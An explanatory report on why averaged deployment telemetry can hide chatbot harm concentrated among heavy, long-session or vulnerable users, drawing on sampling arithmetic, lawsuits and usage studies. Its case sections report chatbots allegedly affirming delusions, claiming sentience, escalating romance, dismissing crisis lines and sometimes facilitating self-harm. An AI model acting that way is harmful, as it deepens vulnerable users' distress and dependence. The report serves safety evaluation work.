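# Weighting rare heavy-use interactions when judging a deployed model's safety

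## Why an average over all conversations can hide harm

Companies that run AI chatbots judge a released model's safety partly from deployment telemetry, the records of how people use it. These include conversations, counts of messages and active users, and automatic flags on worrying exchanges. Most conversations are short and ordinary, such as requests for recipes or spreadsheet formulas, and they will dominate the result if a provider divides the number of conversations that went wrong by the total. That rate can fall while the model becomes more dangerous for the few people who talk to it for hours a day or turn to it in a crisis. Deciding how much weight to give those rare interactions involves both statistics and values.

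### Who holds the records and what they do with them

The main reason to monitor a model after release is that tests before release take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the range of real use, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST. The report also describes how scattered the evidence is. A developer whose model is built into another firm's product often does not know how people use it unless that firm shares the information, and activity logs may contain personal data that the firm cannot legally share without consent.

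Outsiders checking a provider's verdict see far less data than the provider does, and often have to work from summaries or from the conversations of an unusual group of users. OpenAI has written on its alignment research blog that laboratories usually cannot give conversations to academics or independent researchers because they are private. Companies instead publish summary statistics, which nobody outside can re-analyse, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) point out in *How People Use ChatGPT*. To get around this, they paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete histories, 202,590 conversations in all. Some collections are public, such as WildChat, which came from a free chatbot service whose users agreed to publication. But Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with the records of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's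 Bing Copilot and found that WildChat heavily over-represents practised "power" users.

OpenAI has published the most detail on turning usage data into a safety judgement. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes a procedure that starts with a uniform sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic. For each message, the new model writes the next reply to the conversation up to that point, and an automatic grader decides whether the reply shows one of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The resulting rates can inform the decision to release the model. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic to check whether the predicted rates were accurate.

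The study covered about 1.3 million conversations but left out temporary chats, business and API traffic, conversations with attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. Even with that many conversations, the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

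### Units, prevalence and failure rates

A message is a single entry by the user or the model. A conversation is the sequence of messages in one session, and researchers often measure its length in turns, each consisting of a prompt and its reply. A user may have one conversation or several thousand. Any rate has to be calculated over one of these units, and the choice can greatly change how safe a model appears. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) used an AI judge to score the 15,555 health conversations among the donated histories on a seven-point scale, giving each conversation the score of its worst reply. About one in five conversations was rated high-risk, but between 52% and 62% of users in each country had received at least one high-risk reply. Neither figure corrects the other, because they are rates of different units.

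Prevalence is the share of units in which something occurs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. This estimate describes ChatGPT's users. A separate measure, the failure rate, describes how well the model responds to them. It is the share of a stated set of interactions in which evaluators judge the model's response unsafe.

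A failure rate depends on which set of conversations is measured. On a test of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's graders found that the updated model complied with the company's policies 91% of the time. The company rightly warns that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic. Likewise, a very low failure rate across average traffic is no evidence that the model does well with someone in danger, because very few of those conversations involve such a person.

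An evaluator can separate different kinds of use by dividing the traffic into non-overlapping groups, called strata, before sampling. Hicke and Tomlinson grouped Copilot users by how many days they had used the product in six months. Few people are active on many days, so a plain random sample would have included hardly any frequent users. The researchers instead drew about 250 users for each number of active days, from one up to fifty or more, which gave them enough frequent users to study.

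### The arithmetic of dilution

Typical conversations are very short. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had shared publicly from five chatbots and found a median length of two turns. The median was one turn in WildChat and another large public collection. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which analyzes the same material as *ShareChat*, gives a median of three exchanges for Google's Gemini but a mean of 11.2, because a minority of conversations are very long. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports a similar pattern for one deployed customer-service agent, where 24.3% of conversations had a single user turn, the median was three, and the 95th percentile was ten.

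Suppose a provider has records of 1,000,000 conversations, and a conversation counts as a failure if it contains at least one unsafe reply. Ordinary conversations make up 99.5% of the total and fail at a rate of 0.01%. The other 0.5% belong to the heavy-use tail, the small share of use with far more messages, hours or emotional intensity than is typical, and they fail at a rate of 2%. These figures are invented to give round results and are not estimates for any real product. The table compares them with figures for a possible replacement model, which halves the ordinary failure rate but does worse in heavy use.

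| Stratum | Conversations | Failure rate, current model | Expected failures, current model | Failure rate, new model | Expected failures, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 995,000 | 0.01% | 99.5 | 0.005% | 49.75 |
| Heavy-use | 5,000 | 2% | 100 | 2.8% | 140 |
| All | 1,000,000 | about 0.020% | 199.5 | about 0.019% | 189.75 |

The overall failure rate is the average of the two strata's rates, each weighted by its stratum's share of conversations. For the current model that is 0.995 × 0.01% plus 0.005 × 2%, or 0.01995%, roughly one failure in 5,000 conversations. This low average hides the rate in the heavy-use stratum, where one conversation in 50 fails, a hundred times the published average. That stratum contains only one conversation in 200 but accounts for half of all failures.

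Suppose the provider cannot have experts read a million conversations and draws 10,000 at random. About 50 of them will be heavy-use conversations, and at a 2% failure rate those 50 will contain one failure on average. Each conversation in the sample has a 0.005 × 0.02 chance of being a heavy-use failure, or one in 10,000, so the probability that the sample contains none is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, about 37%. An evaluator who finds one failure among the 50 learns little more, since a true rate of 1% or 4% could easily have produced the same result.

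A larger sample would fix that shortage but not the problem with averaging. The new model has about 190 expected failures in total, compared with 199.5 for the old one, an improvement of about 5%, but its failure rate in heavy use is 40% higher. A provider that read every conversation and labelled each one correctly would still report, accurately, that the new model fails less often. The heavy-use rate could rise to just under 3%, about 50% higher than the old model's, without making the overall rate worse.

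The new model has ten fewer failures, which is a reasonable argument for it if a failure does the same damage wherever it happens. The argument is much weaker if most ordinary failures are bad advice that users ignore, while the heavy-use failures reach people who have come to rely on the chatbot and act on what it tells them. We can't tell from the failure counts which is true.

Real data show similar concentrations, at least in what automatic detectors flag. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings shown to chatbot users, reports that conversations about physical health made up under 6% of the sample, yet the detector flagged 68.8% of their turns. A flag does not establish that anyone was harmed, and these conversations were grouped by topic rather than by heavy use. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) address heavy use in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*,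 a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They warn that platform-wide averages or samples may miss effects on a small group.

### Long conversations, heavy users and vulnerable users

In the fictional population, all the risk falls under one label. In practice, people use "the tail" to mean long conversations, heavy users, or vulnerable users, and these categories overlap only partly. A novelist who revises a chapter over 300 messages and then stays away for a month has had a long conversation but is not a heavy user. An accountant who asks forty quick questions every working day is a heavy user whose conversations are all short. A sixteen-year-old with an eating disorder who opens the app once to ask how long a person can safely fast is vulnerable but sends only one message. Someone in a manic episode who writes to the chatbot through the night for three weeks fits all three categories.

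Usage studies show that heavy users don't necessarily have long conversations. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied 300 WildChat users who each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. These users averaged 418 conversations each, but only 2.6 turns per conversation. Among 300 people who donated their ChatGPT histories to the same researchers, the number of conversations was similar, but the average length was 6.0 turns. Heavy use and longer conversations overlap somewhat in Hicke and Tomlinson's data, where the most active Copilot users sent more messages per conversation than occasional users did. But many heavy users are people for whom the tool works, since the most active Copilot users also brought more complex and more professional tasks and finished more of them.

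Vulnerability is the hardest of the three to see in telemetry, because it depends on a person's age, mental state or circumstances. Advice about fasting poses little risk to a healthy adult but a serious risk to someone with an ulcer. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had their AI judge rescore 5,657 of the health conversations using a profile of what the user had disclosed in earlier conversations. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked acceptable in isolation were then rated high-risk, and fitness coaching moved from among the safest topics to among the riskiest. The scores come from a model rather than a clinician, and this subset was already riskier than average, so the proportion should not be generalized to all health conversations. Still, when the decisive fact appears only in an earlier conversation, the length and wording of the current one may not indicate the risk.

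Harm to a vulnerable user also doesn't have to build up slowly. In tests with simulated users, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that worrying chatbot behaviour increased on average as conversations went on. In some conversations it built up gradually, while in others it appeared after the first turn and persisted. An evaluator who examined only long conversations would catch the gradual cases but miss short conversations in which the first reply was already a problem. The evidence about heavy users is also limited here, because Phang and colleagues did not study vulnerable users directly.

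If an evaluator draws the strata by message count, the accountant falls in the heavy-use group and the sixteen-year-old stays among the ordinary conversations. Harmless conversations in the heavy-use group can then dilute the harmful ones, which the group was meant to prevent. The hypothetical 2% failure rate is an average over 5,000 conversations, and it would be the same if 500 of them had a 20% failure rate and the other 4,500 never failed.

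Anyone who makes or checks a safety judgement therefore has to decide what to count and which groups to separate. They then have to sample the rare groups more heavily and use sampling weights so that the results represent all use again. Finding the rare cases requires automatic filters and careful labelling, and long conversations need separate tests. The evaluator can reach a verdict only after these steps, and reaching it includes choosing a severity weight for each kind of failure, which sets how much that failure counts.

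## What the self-harm and companion chatbot cases show

Most public evidence about individuals harmed while using a chatbot comes from lawsuits. Families and surviving users have the chat histories, and some complaints also include figures from the provider's own monitoring, which outsiders rarely see. But plaintiffs' lawyers choose what to quote, and judges have so far decided only procedural questions and which claims may proceed. No ruling reported by October 2026 has decided whether a chatbot caused a death.

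### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, 14, used Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. His mother sued the company in October 2024, after he became emotionally attached to a chatbot and died by suicide, according to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025). The judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protects chatbot output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, so no court has tested any account of how intensively he used the app or what the company's systems detected.

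An evaluator would struggle to detect emotional attachment by grading single replies. A character telling the user it missed him may be harmless in a single evening of role-play, but may contribute to attachment after months of daily contact.

The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death contains much more detail about monitoring. Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes their figures. They allege that by March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, and that he mentioned suicide 213 times while the chatbot mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's automatic moderation allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with a confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%. They say the number of flagged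 messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

If those numbers are right, the software flagged many individual messages. A reviewer who looked only at messages scoring above 90% would have seen 23 of the 377, or about 6%. Lowering the threshold to 50% would have shown nearly half of them. But at either threshold, the reviewer would need to count flags per user per week to notice that they had risen at least sevenfold in four months. The parents also allege that the last image he uploaded, on the day he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk. His account had by then produced months of flagged messages, which the score apparently did not take into account.

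A random sample of traffic would almost certainly have missed Raine. The plaintiffs' lawyers in a group of related cases put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 700 million in August 2025, over 200 million more than in March, which implies about 500 million in the spring. Each active user sends at least one message, so a uniform sample of one million messages from a week that spring would have included at most about one in 500. Raine had about 20 flagged messages in his worst week, so the chance of the sample containing any of them was at most about 4%. The actual chance was much lower because most people send more than one message a week.

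OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 weekly users should include about 15 such people. An evaluator could confirm that they exist and read some of the replies they get, but 15 people are too few to calculate a reliable failure rate. One conversation from each person also would not show whose situation was getting worse.

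OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In a November 2025 court filing, the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it of recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). His parents say that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not, according to Fortune (2025). Both accounts can be accurate. Many of these conversations would pass an evaluation that checks whether the model ever pointed the user to help, but might fail one that scores each conversation by its worst reply.

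### Cases that would have been harder to detect

Allan Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025. His lawyers' summary, in the court papers published with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), attributes an "AI-related delusional disorder" to his use of ChatGPT. The same document also lists suicidal ideation for two other surviving plaintiffs, but not for Brooks, so a self-harm filter might never flag an account like his. Sampling single replies is not much better, because a reviewer who sees one enthusiastic response can't tell that the chatbot has been praising the same false idea for weeks.

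Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in 2025 at the age of 24. Her mother sued OpenAI in June 2026. The complaint, as reported in The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026), alleges that Carrier told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times and that OpenAI's systems never flagged the conversations for human review. She had started in 2023 with questions about computers and gaming consoles, and began discussing suicide the following year. The chatbot at first directed her to crisis services. Her mother alleges that it later criticised Carrier's partner and agreed with Carrier that crisis lines were unhelpful. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that the version she used is no longer available and that it has kept improving responses in acute situations with advice from mental health experts.

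Her mother's allegation concerns human review, so automatic flags may still have existed. But if the dozen disclosures were spread over a year or more, they came roughly once a month, and an alarm set to catch a pattern like Raine's, with 20 flagged messages in a week, would have missed her. A provider also can't assume that someone else will notice. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend.

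A user can also move from ordinary to intense use over several years. In early 2023 Austin Gordon asked ChatGPT for silly stories and the weight of an average rhinoceros. On Valentine's Day 2024 he told it that he loved it, to see what would happen, and it replied that it appreciated him too. When he said it again in 2025, it replied that it loved him too. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) traces this change through Gordon's chat records and the lawsuit that his mother, Stephanie Gray, filed in January 2026. She alleges that by late 2024 he and the chatbot had nicknames for each other. Gordon died by suicide in October 2025, aged 40.

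An evaluator who assigned Gordon to a stratum in 2023 would have put him with the ordinary users, and by 2025 that label would have been badly out of date. The two replies to his declaration come close to an accidental experiment on how the product changed, but more than the model differed between them. His mother's complaint also describes a memory feature that stored and reused information about him, so a test with a fresh account might not have produced the second reply.

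The case of Mathias Habib, who was 15, is the clearest counterexample to the idea that harm requires extreme use. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents his family, announced the lawsuit in October 2026. The lawsuit alleges that he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering. His father describes "a few conversations" over three months, but a lawyer for the family describes months of philosophical conversations, which suggests there were more. The announcement includes no message counts and no reply from OpenAI.

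If the father's description is accurate, his son would have counted as an ordinary user by hours or messages. Searching conversations for mental health topics might not have identified him either, since a teenager asking whether life has meaning could be doing homework. His age was probably the most useful warning sign, if OpenAI knew it. These are only the plaintiffs' claims, but the case gives evaluators a reason to sample minors separately even when their use is light.

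### Where the lawsuits stand

In February 2026, the Superior Court of California ordered that 12 cases proceed together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. They include the suits brought by Raine's parents, by Brooks and by Gray. OpenAI supported the request, while Raine's parents opposed it. Coordination lets one judge manage shared evidence and motions, but does not determine who is right. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that their original eight cases belonged together partly because all of them concern GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

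By August, Judge Ethan Schulman had approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in the coordinated litigation, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Carrier's mother filed in the same San Francisco court, and the Habib family's lawyers expect their case to join the coordinated proceeding. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. That ruling also left the question of cause open.

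State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general followed on October 14. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). If the cases go forward, courts may have to examine what evidence OpenAI had for those statements.

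### The logs of 19 users who reported harm

Complaints quote selected passages, so they can't show how common such passages were in a user's history. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined whole logs instead. The Stanford-led team obtained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using a chatbot, or whose relatives had reported it for them.

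The researchers recruited participants between September 2025 and January 2026 through a survey advertised on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, which supports people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Journalists also referred some people whose stories they had investigated. The team left out eight logs in languages other than English, files it could not easily process, and logs without signs of delusion. Only four participants, three men and one woman aged 30 to 55, gave demographic details. Where the model was known, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and about 12% with GPT-5.

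The researchers developed 28 codes to describe the logs, each defining something a user or chatbot might do in a message. They started with 53 candidates and refined them by reading samples, labelling them separately and discussing disagreements, with a psychiatrist on the team. The codes fall into five groups: flattery and agreement, romantic or friendly attachment, delusional content, the user's mental health, and harm to the user or others. A language model then scored every message from 0 to 10 on each relevant code, seeing only that message and the three before it. Its labels agreed moderately well with those of human readers overall, but much less well for some codes.

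All 19 users treated the chatbot as if it were sentient and expressed a friendly or romantic bond with it. Averaged across participants, users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of theirs. Chatbots gave the user or the conversation grand significance in 37.5% of their messages. One participant came to believe that they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies, and the chatbot praised them for it. Another began by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing.

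Moore and colleagues also examined whether certain messages came before long stretches of conversation. For each code they fitted a regression:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the code is present, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (share of the conversation already completed) + error

At the same relative point in a conversation, the expected remaining length after a message with the code is *e*^β₁ times the expected remaining length after a message without it. For romantic interest, this ratio was above two. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was also 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. Neither result establishes that romantic replies keep people talking, because users who are already deeply involved may both have longer conversations and draw out more romantic replies.

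The team treated suicidal messages more carefully. Two researchers read all 81 user messages that the language model had identified as expressing suicidal thoughts or a wish to self-harm, and confirmed 69. Only three participants sent five or more such messages, and one participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

After these 69 messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one reply can do several of these things, and the researchers counted anything in the next three messages. They had confirmed the users' messages by hand, but a model labelled the chatbot's replies. When human readers checked ten replies that the model had labelled as facilitating self-harm,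 they agreed on only three, so the 9.9% may well be too high.

The researchers also confirmed 82 user messages about violence towards others. They give two different figures for how often the chatbot encouraged it, 33.3% and 17%, so neither is reliable without checking the underlying labels.

Even in these logs, which came from people already known to have been harmed, only 69 of 391,562 messages were suicidal, or about one in 5,700. An evaluator who drew 1,000 of the messages at random would have an 84% chance of finding no suicidal ones. Uniform sampling can therefore miss such messages even within a high-risk group.

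### Many short conversations in a long history

The median conversation in the study had 14 messages, or about seven exchanges. The mean was about 82, and the longest conversation had 5,067. The table gives figures for six of the 19 participants, with means calculated from the totals that Moore and colleagues report.

| Participant | Conversations | Messages | Mean messages per conversation | Median | Longest |
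|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest log | 984 | 121,415 | 123 | 31 | 1,418 |
| Second-largest log | 323 | 67,759 | 210 | 106 | 5,067 |
| Man, 50 or over | 527 | 25,657 | 49 | 6 | 1,542 |
| Man in his thirties | 624 | 17,952 | 29 | 8.5 | 706 |
| Woman in her forties | 50 | 5,311 | 106 | 11.5 | 625 |
| Smallest log | 1 | 125 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| All 19 participants | 4,761 | 391,562 | 82 | 14 | 5,067 |

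The man aged 50 or over had one conversation of more than 1,500 messages, but half of his 527 conversations had six messages or fewer. Of the fourteen participants who supplied more than one conversation, seven had a median conversation length of 12 messages or fewer. If a provider put only conversations of more than 50 messages in its heavy-use stratum, most of these people's conversations would count as ordinary.

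What an evaluator sees in these logs depends on whether they sample conversations or messages. The shorter half of the conversations have at most 14 messages each and together can hold no more than about 9% of all the messages. A conversation drawn at random would therefore be one of these short ones about half the time, while a message drawn at random would come from one less than one time in ten. Sampling conversations would make the harmed users look much more ordinary than sampling messages would.

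Neither method shows that the conversations belong to one person, so the provider has to link them through an account or another identifier. Eleven of the logs had usable dates, and they covered between 346 and 1,006 days. The person with the largest log exchanged an average of about 208 messages a day with the chatbot over 583 days. Beliefs also carried over from one conversation to the next. One participant had the chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into many new conversations. Someone who read only one of those conversations would see a strange opening message but wouldn't learn that the user had been refining it for some time.

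Linking conversations also means choosing how to average. Two participants supplied 48% of the messages, so a rate calculated over the pooled messages largely reflects those two. The model labelled 45,086 chatbot messages as expressing romantic interest, or roughly 23% of all chatbot messages if chatbots wrote about half of the total. Weighting each participant equally gives a rate of 9.1%, which describes the average participant's experience.

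### What cases selected for harm can and cannot show

Lawsuits and the Moore study both cover people who entered the record because something had gone wrong. This limits the evidence, but the cases still help show how failures happen. A single well-documented log can prove that a model will agree with a dangerous belief, or that a monitoring system can flag a user hundreds of times without anyone stepping in. Evaluators can then test for the same failure elsewhere, as DelusionEval does for long conversations, using similar logs. Most of the evidence concerns GPT-4o, so it can suggest what to test in a newer model but can't establish whether that model will fail in the same way.

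These cases don't show how often harm occurs. When Carrier's mother sued, her lawyers counted 18 similar suits in the coordinated proceeding. Dividing 18 by hundreds of millions of users would give a tiny rate, but only of how often families discover a chat history, find a lawyer and decide to sue. Far more people could have been harmed, and some of the lawsuits may involve deaths that ChatGPT did not contribute to.

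Selection can also distort the apparent pattern of harm. In the invented population, the current model has 100 expected failures in heavy use and 99.5 in ordinary use. Suppose that one in ten heavy-use failures reaches a court, a journalist or a researcher, because those users leave long records and their families notice the change in them. Suppose also that one in a hundred ordinary-use failures does. The resulting collection has about 11 cases, ten of them from heavy use. Anyone who studied only that collection would conclude that heavy use accounts for over 90% of failures, when the true share is half. They also could not calculate the failure rate in either stratum, because that requires the number of conversations that went well.

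The same gap makes it hard to design an alarm from these cases. By the family's figures, if staff had reviewed every account with 20 flagged messages in a week, they would have reviewed Raine's. The complaint does not include the number of other accounts that pass that threshold, or how many of them belong to crime novelists, crisis counsellors or people who were in distress and recovered. Human review would be practical for a few thousand accounts but not for several million.

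Causation is even harder to establish. Heavy use may worsen a person's mental state, but people may also use a chatbot more because their mental state is already worsening. OpenAI relies partly on this second possibility in its defence in the Raine case, pointing to suicidal thoughts that Raine had before he used ChatGPT. The plaintiffs could answer that a chatbot can still do great harm to someone who was already at risk, and this seems right. But to find out how much difference ChatGPT made, researchers would need to compare Raine with similar people who used it less or received different replies, because a closer reading of his chat history cannot show this.

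Moore and colleagues describe their sample as small and unrepresentative, and call for longitudinal studies that could test for causal links. They also recommend that companies share anonymised records of harmful events with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which worrying use led to no reported harm. The borderline cases would be especially valuable because researchers could compare users who came to harm with users who behaved similarly and did not.

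## How far risk is concentrated among heavy users

The lawsuits and donated logs can't show whether heavy users run a greater risk than everyone else. An evaluator deciding how much attention to give heavy users needs to know both that and their share of the total harm, since a small group may face a very high risk and still account for few of the cases.

### Relative risk and share of harm

Let W be heavy users' share of all users, and let R be their relative risk, which is their chance of harm divided by an ordinary user's chance. If an ordinary user's chance is r, then among N users the heavy group has N × W × R × r expected cases and everyone else has N × (1 − W) × r. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two cancels N and r:

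heavy users' share of harm = W × R / (W × R + 1 − W)

If 1% of users are heavy users and each has ten times the risk of an ordinary user, heavy users account for about 9% of cases. If they have a hundred times the risk, they account for about 50%.

| Heavy users as a share of all users | Share of harm at twice the ordinary risk | At 10 times | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 33% |
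| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 84% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |

The formula also works for conversations, as long as W and R use the same unit. In the invented population, heavy-use conversations are 0.5% of the total and fail 200 times as often as ordinary ones, so they account for about half of all failures.

If the heaviest 1% of users have ten times the ordinary risk, 91% of cases still occur among everyone else. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described this pattern in the 1980s. It is known as the prevention paradox, in which many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. A reviewer would still find cases ten times as often in heavy users' histories as in ordinary users' histories. This supports sampling heavy users more densely while keeping ordinary users in the sample.

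How concentrated the risk appears depends partly on who the evaluator counts as a heavy user. To account for half the cases, the top 1% of users would need 99 times the risk of other users, while the top 10% would need only nine times. But a wider group includes lighter users, whose risk is probably lower, so the group's relative risk will usually fall as it widens.

To use the formula for serious harm, an evaluator would need R for outcomes such as suicide attempts or psychotic episodes. The large usage studies measure milder or more indirect indicators, such as emotional language, survey scores and conversations flagged as risky by a classifier. These studies can suggest where R might be high, but none of them provides a value for the table.

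### Emotional use among ChatGPT's heaviest voice users

In a joint OpenAI and MIT study that warned against platform-wide averages, Phang and colleagues analysed over 3 million ChatGPT conversations. They wrote 25 classifiers, each of which uses a language model to detect a particular emotional cue, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling someone "honey". The classifiers made about 36 million judgements, and no person read the conversations.

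The team focused on Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's feature for spoken conversation, because they expected speech to draw out more emotional use. They compared a rolling cohort of "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 by voice messages on at least one day, with randomly chosen voice users. Power users triggered all the classifiers more often, some more than twice as often. In a survey with 4,076 responses, the two groups gave broadly similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did.

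There is no particular reason to expect the ratio of two to carry over to harm, because affectionate language is often harmless and serious harm could be far more concentrated among heavy users. If the ratio did carry over, it would matter little, because with W at 1%, heavy users would account for about 2% of cases.

Among about 6,000 power users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English, most triggered most classifiers rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The classifiers fired regularly only for the tenth of users with the highest rates, and for a few users they fired in more than half of conversations.

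The researchers ranked users by how often each classifier fired, separately for each classifier, and not by hours of use, so this result doesn't show that the people with the most hours have the most emotional conversations. Ranking people by an outcome always puts much of that outcome in the top group. If an insurer ranks drivers by last year's crashes, the top tenth will have nearly all the crashes even if everyone drives equally well. Luck can't plausibly explain someone who triggers a classifier in half of a large number of conversations, so some people clearly do use ChatGPT much more emotionally than others. But most of the heaviest voice users were not among them, so hours are a rather crude guide to emotional use.

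Phang and colleagues also followed individual power users over time. Among those with at least 14 days of use, most showed flat or falling rates of emotional cues, but a small group showed rising rates. The team could not tell whether the chatbot had influenced these users or something had changed in their lives.

### The 28-day trial

The same project included a randomized trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

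Participants in the trial decided for themselves how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, so hours of use were not randomized. The trial can therefore test whether a voice or a type of task changes people's wellbeing, but its comparison of light and heavy users is observational, like the comparison on the platform.

That comparison points towards greater risk in heavy use. When the team divided participants into ten groups by total time using the chatbot, those in the highest groups socialised less by the end and reported more emotional dependence on it and more compulsive use. The full report of the trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), adds that people who spent more time were also lonelier at the end, after allowing for their loneliness at the start. The link with socialising was modest. Its correlation was −0.217,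 so time spent accounted for about 5% of the variation in how people's socialising changed.

Heavy use in this trial was also very light compared with use reported elsewhere. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65. Adam Raine's alleged use of nearly four hours a day was more than eight times as long. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 people who use chatbots socially. Respondents reported an average of about 5.5 hours a week, or 47 minutes a day, far more than anyone who completed the trial. If harm rises steeply only after an hour or two a day, this trial could not have detected that increase.

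Participants randomly assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for those assigned text. This is reasonable evidence that a provider's design choices can produce heavier use, although an extra 1.8 minutes is too little to test whether heavier use causes harm. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and less sociable over the month, but the trial had no group that avoided chatbots, so holidays or the season might have been responsible.

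### Risky conversations on Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined a different kind of risk in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt the chatbot's moral judgements in place of their own, or act in ways that do not reflect their values. They call this "disempowerment potential", with the word "potential" included because a transcript seldom records what the user went on to believe or do.

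A language model rated each type of risk from none to severe. Severe reality distortion potential, which includes cases where Claude confirmed a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. About one conversation in 300 showed severe user vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that users had actually adopted a distorted belief. They consider this a likely minimum because someone who acts on bad advice may never come back to mention it.

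The rates varied greatly by topic. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three risks, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development. These figures aren't comparable to the 0.076%, which counts only severe cases of one risk.

Rose's paradox, in which a large low-risk group produces more cases than a small high-risk one, could appear here too. About 40% of conversations were about software. If just under 1% of those were flagged, they would contribute about 0.4 flagged conversations per 100 overall. Relationship conversations, flagged at a rate of 8%, would have to make up 5% of traffic to contribute as many. Reviewers would still learn more per conversation from those about relationships, and a flagged conversation about a marriage may well matter more than one about code.

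The chance of a flagged conversation also rose as users showed more emotional attachment to Claude, dependence on it, deference to it or personal vulnerability. This fits the idea that risk concentrates in certain people, but Sharma and colleagues did not follow users from one conversation to the next. They estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. Over a week, those conversations could come from as many as 532,000 different people, from the same 76,000 people every day, or from even fewer if some people have several a day. The per-conversation rate would be the same in each case, but a provider would have far fewer people to find and help if the same people kept returning.

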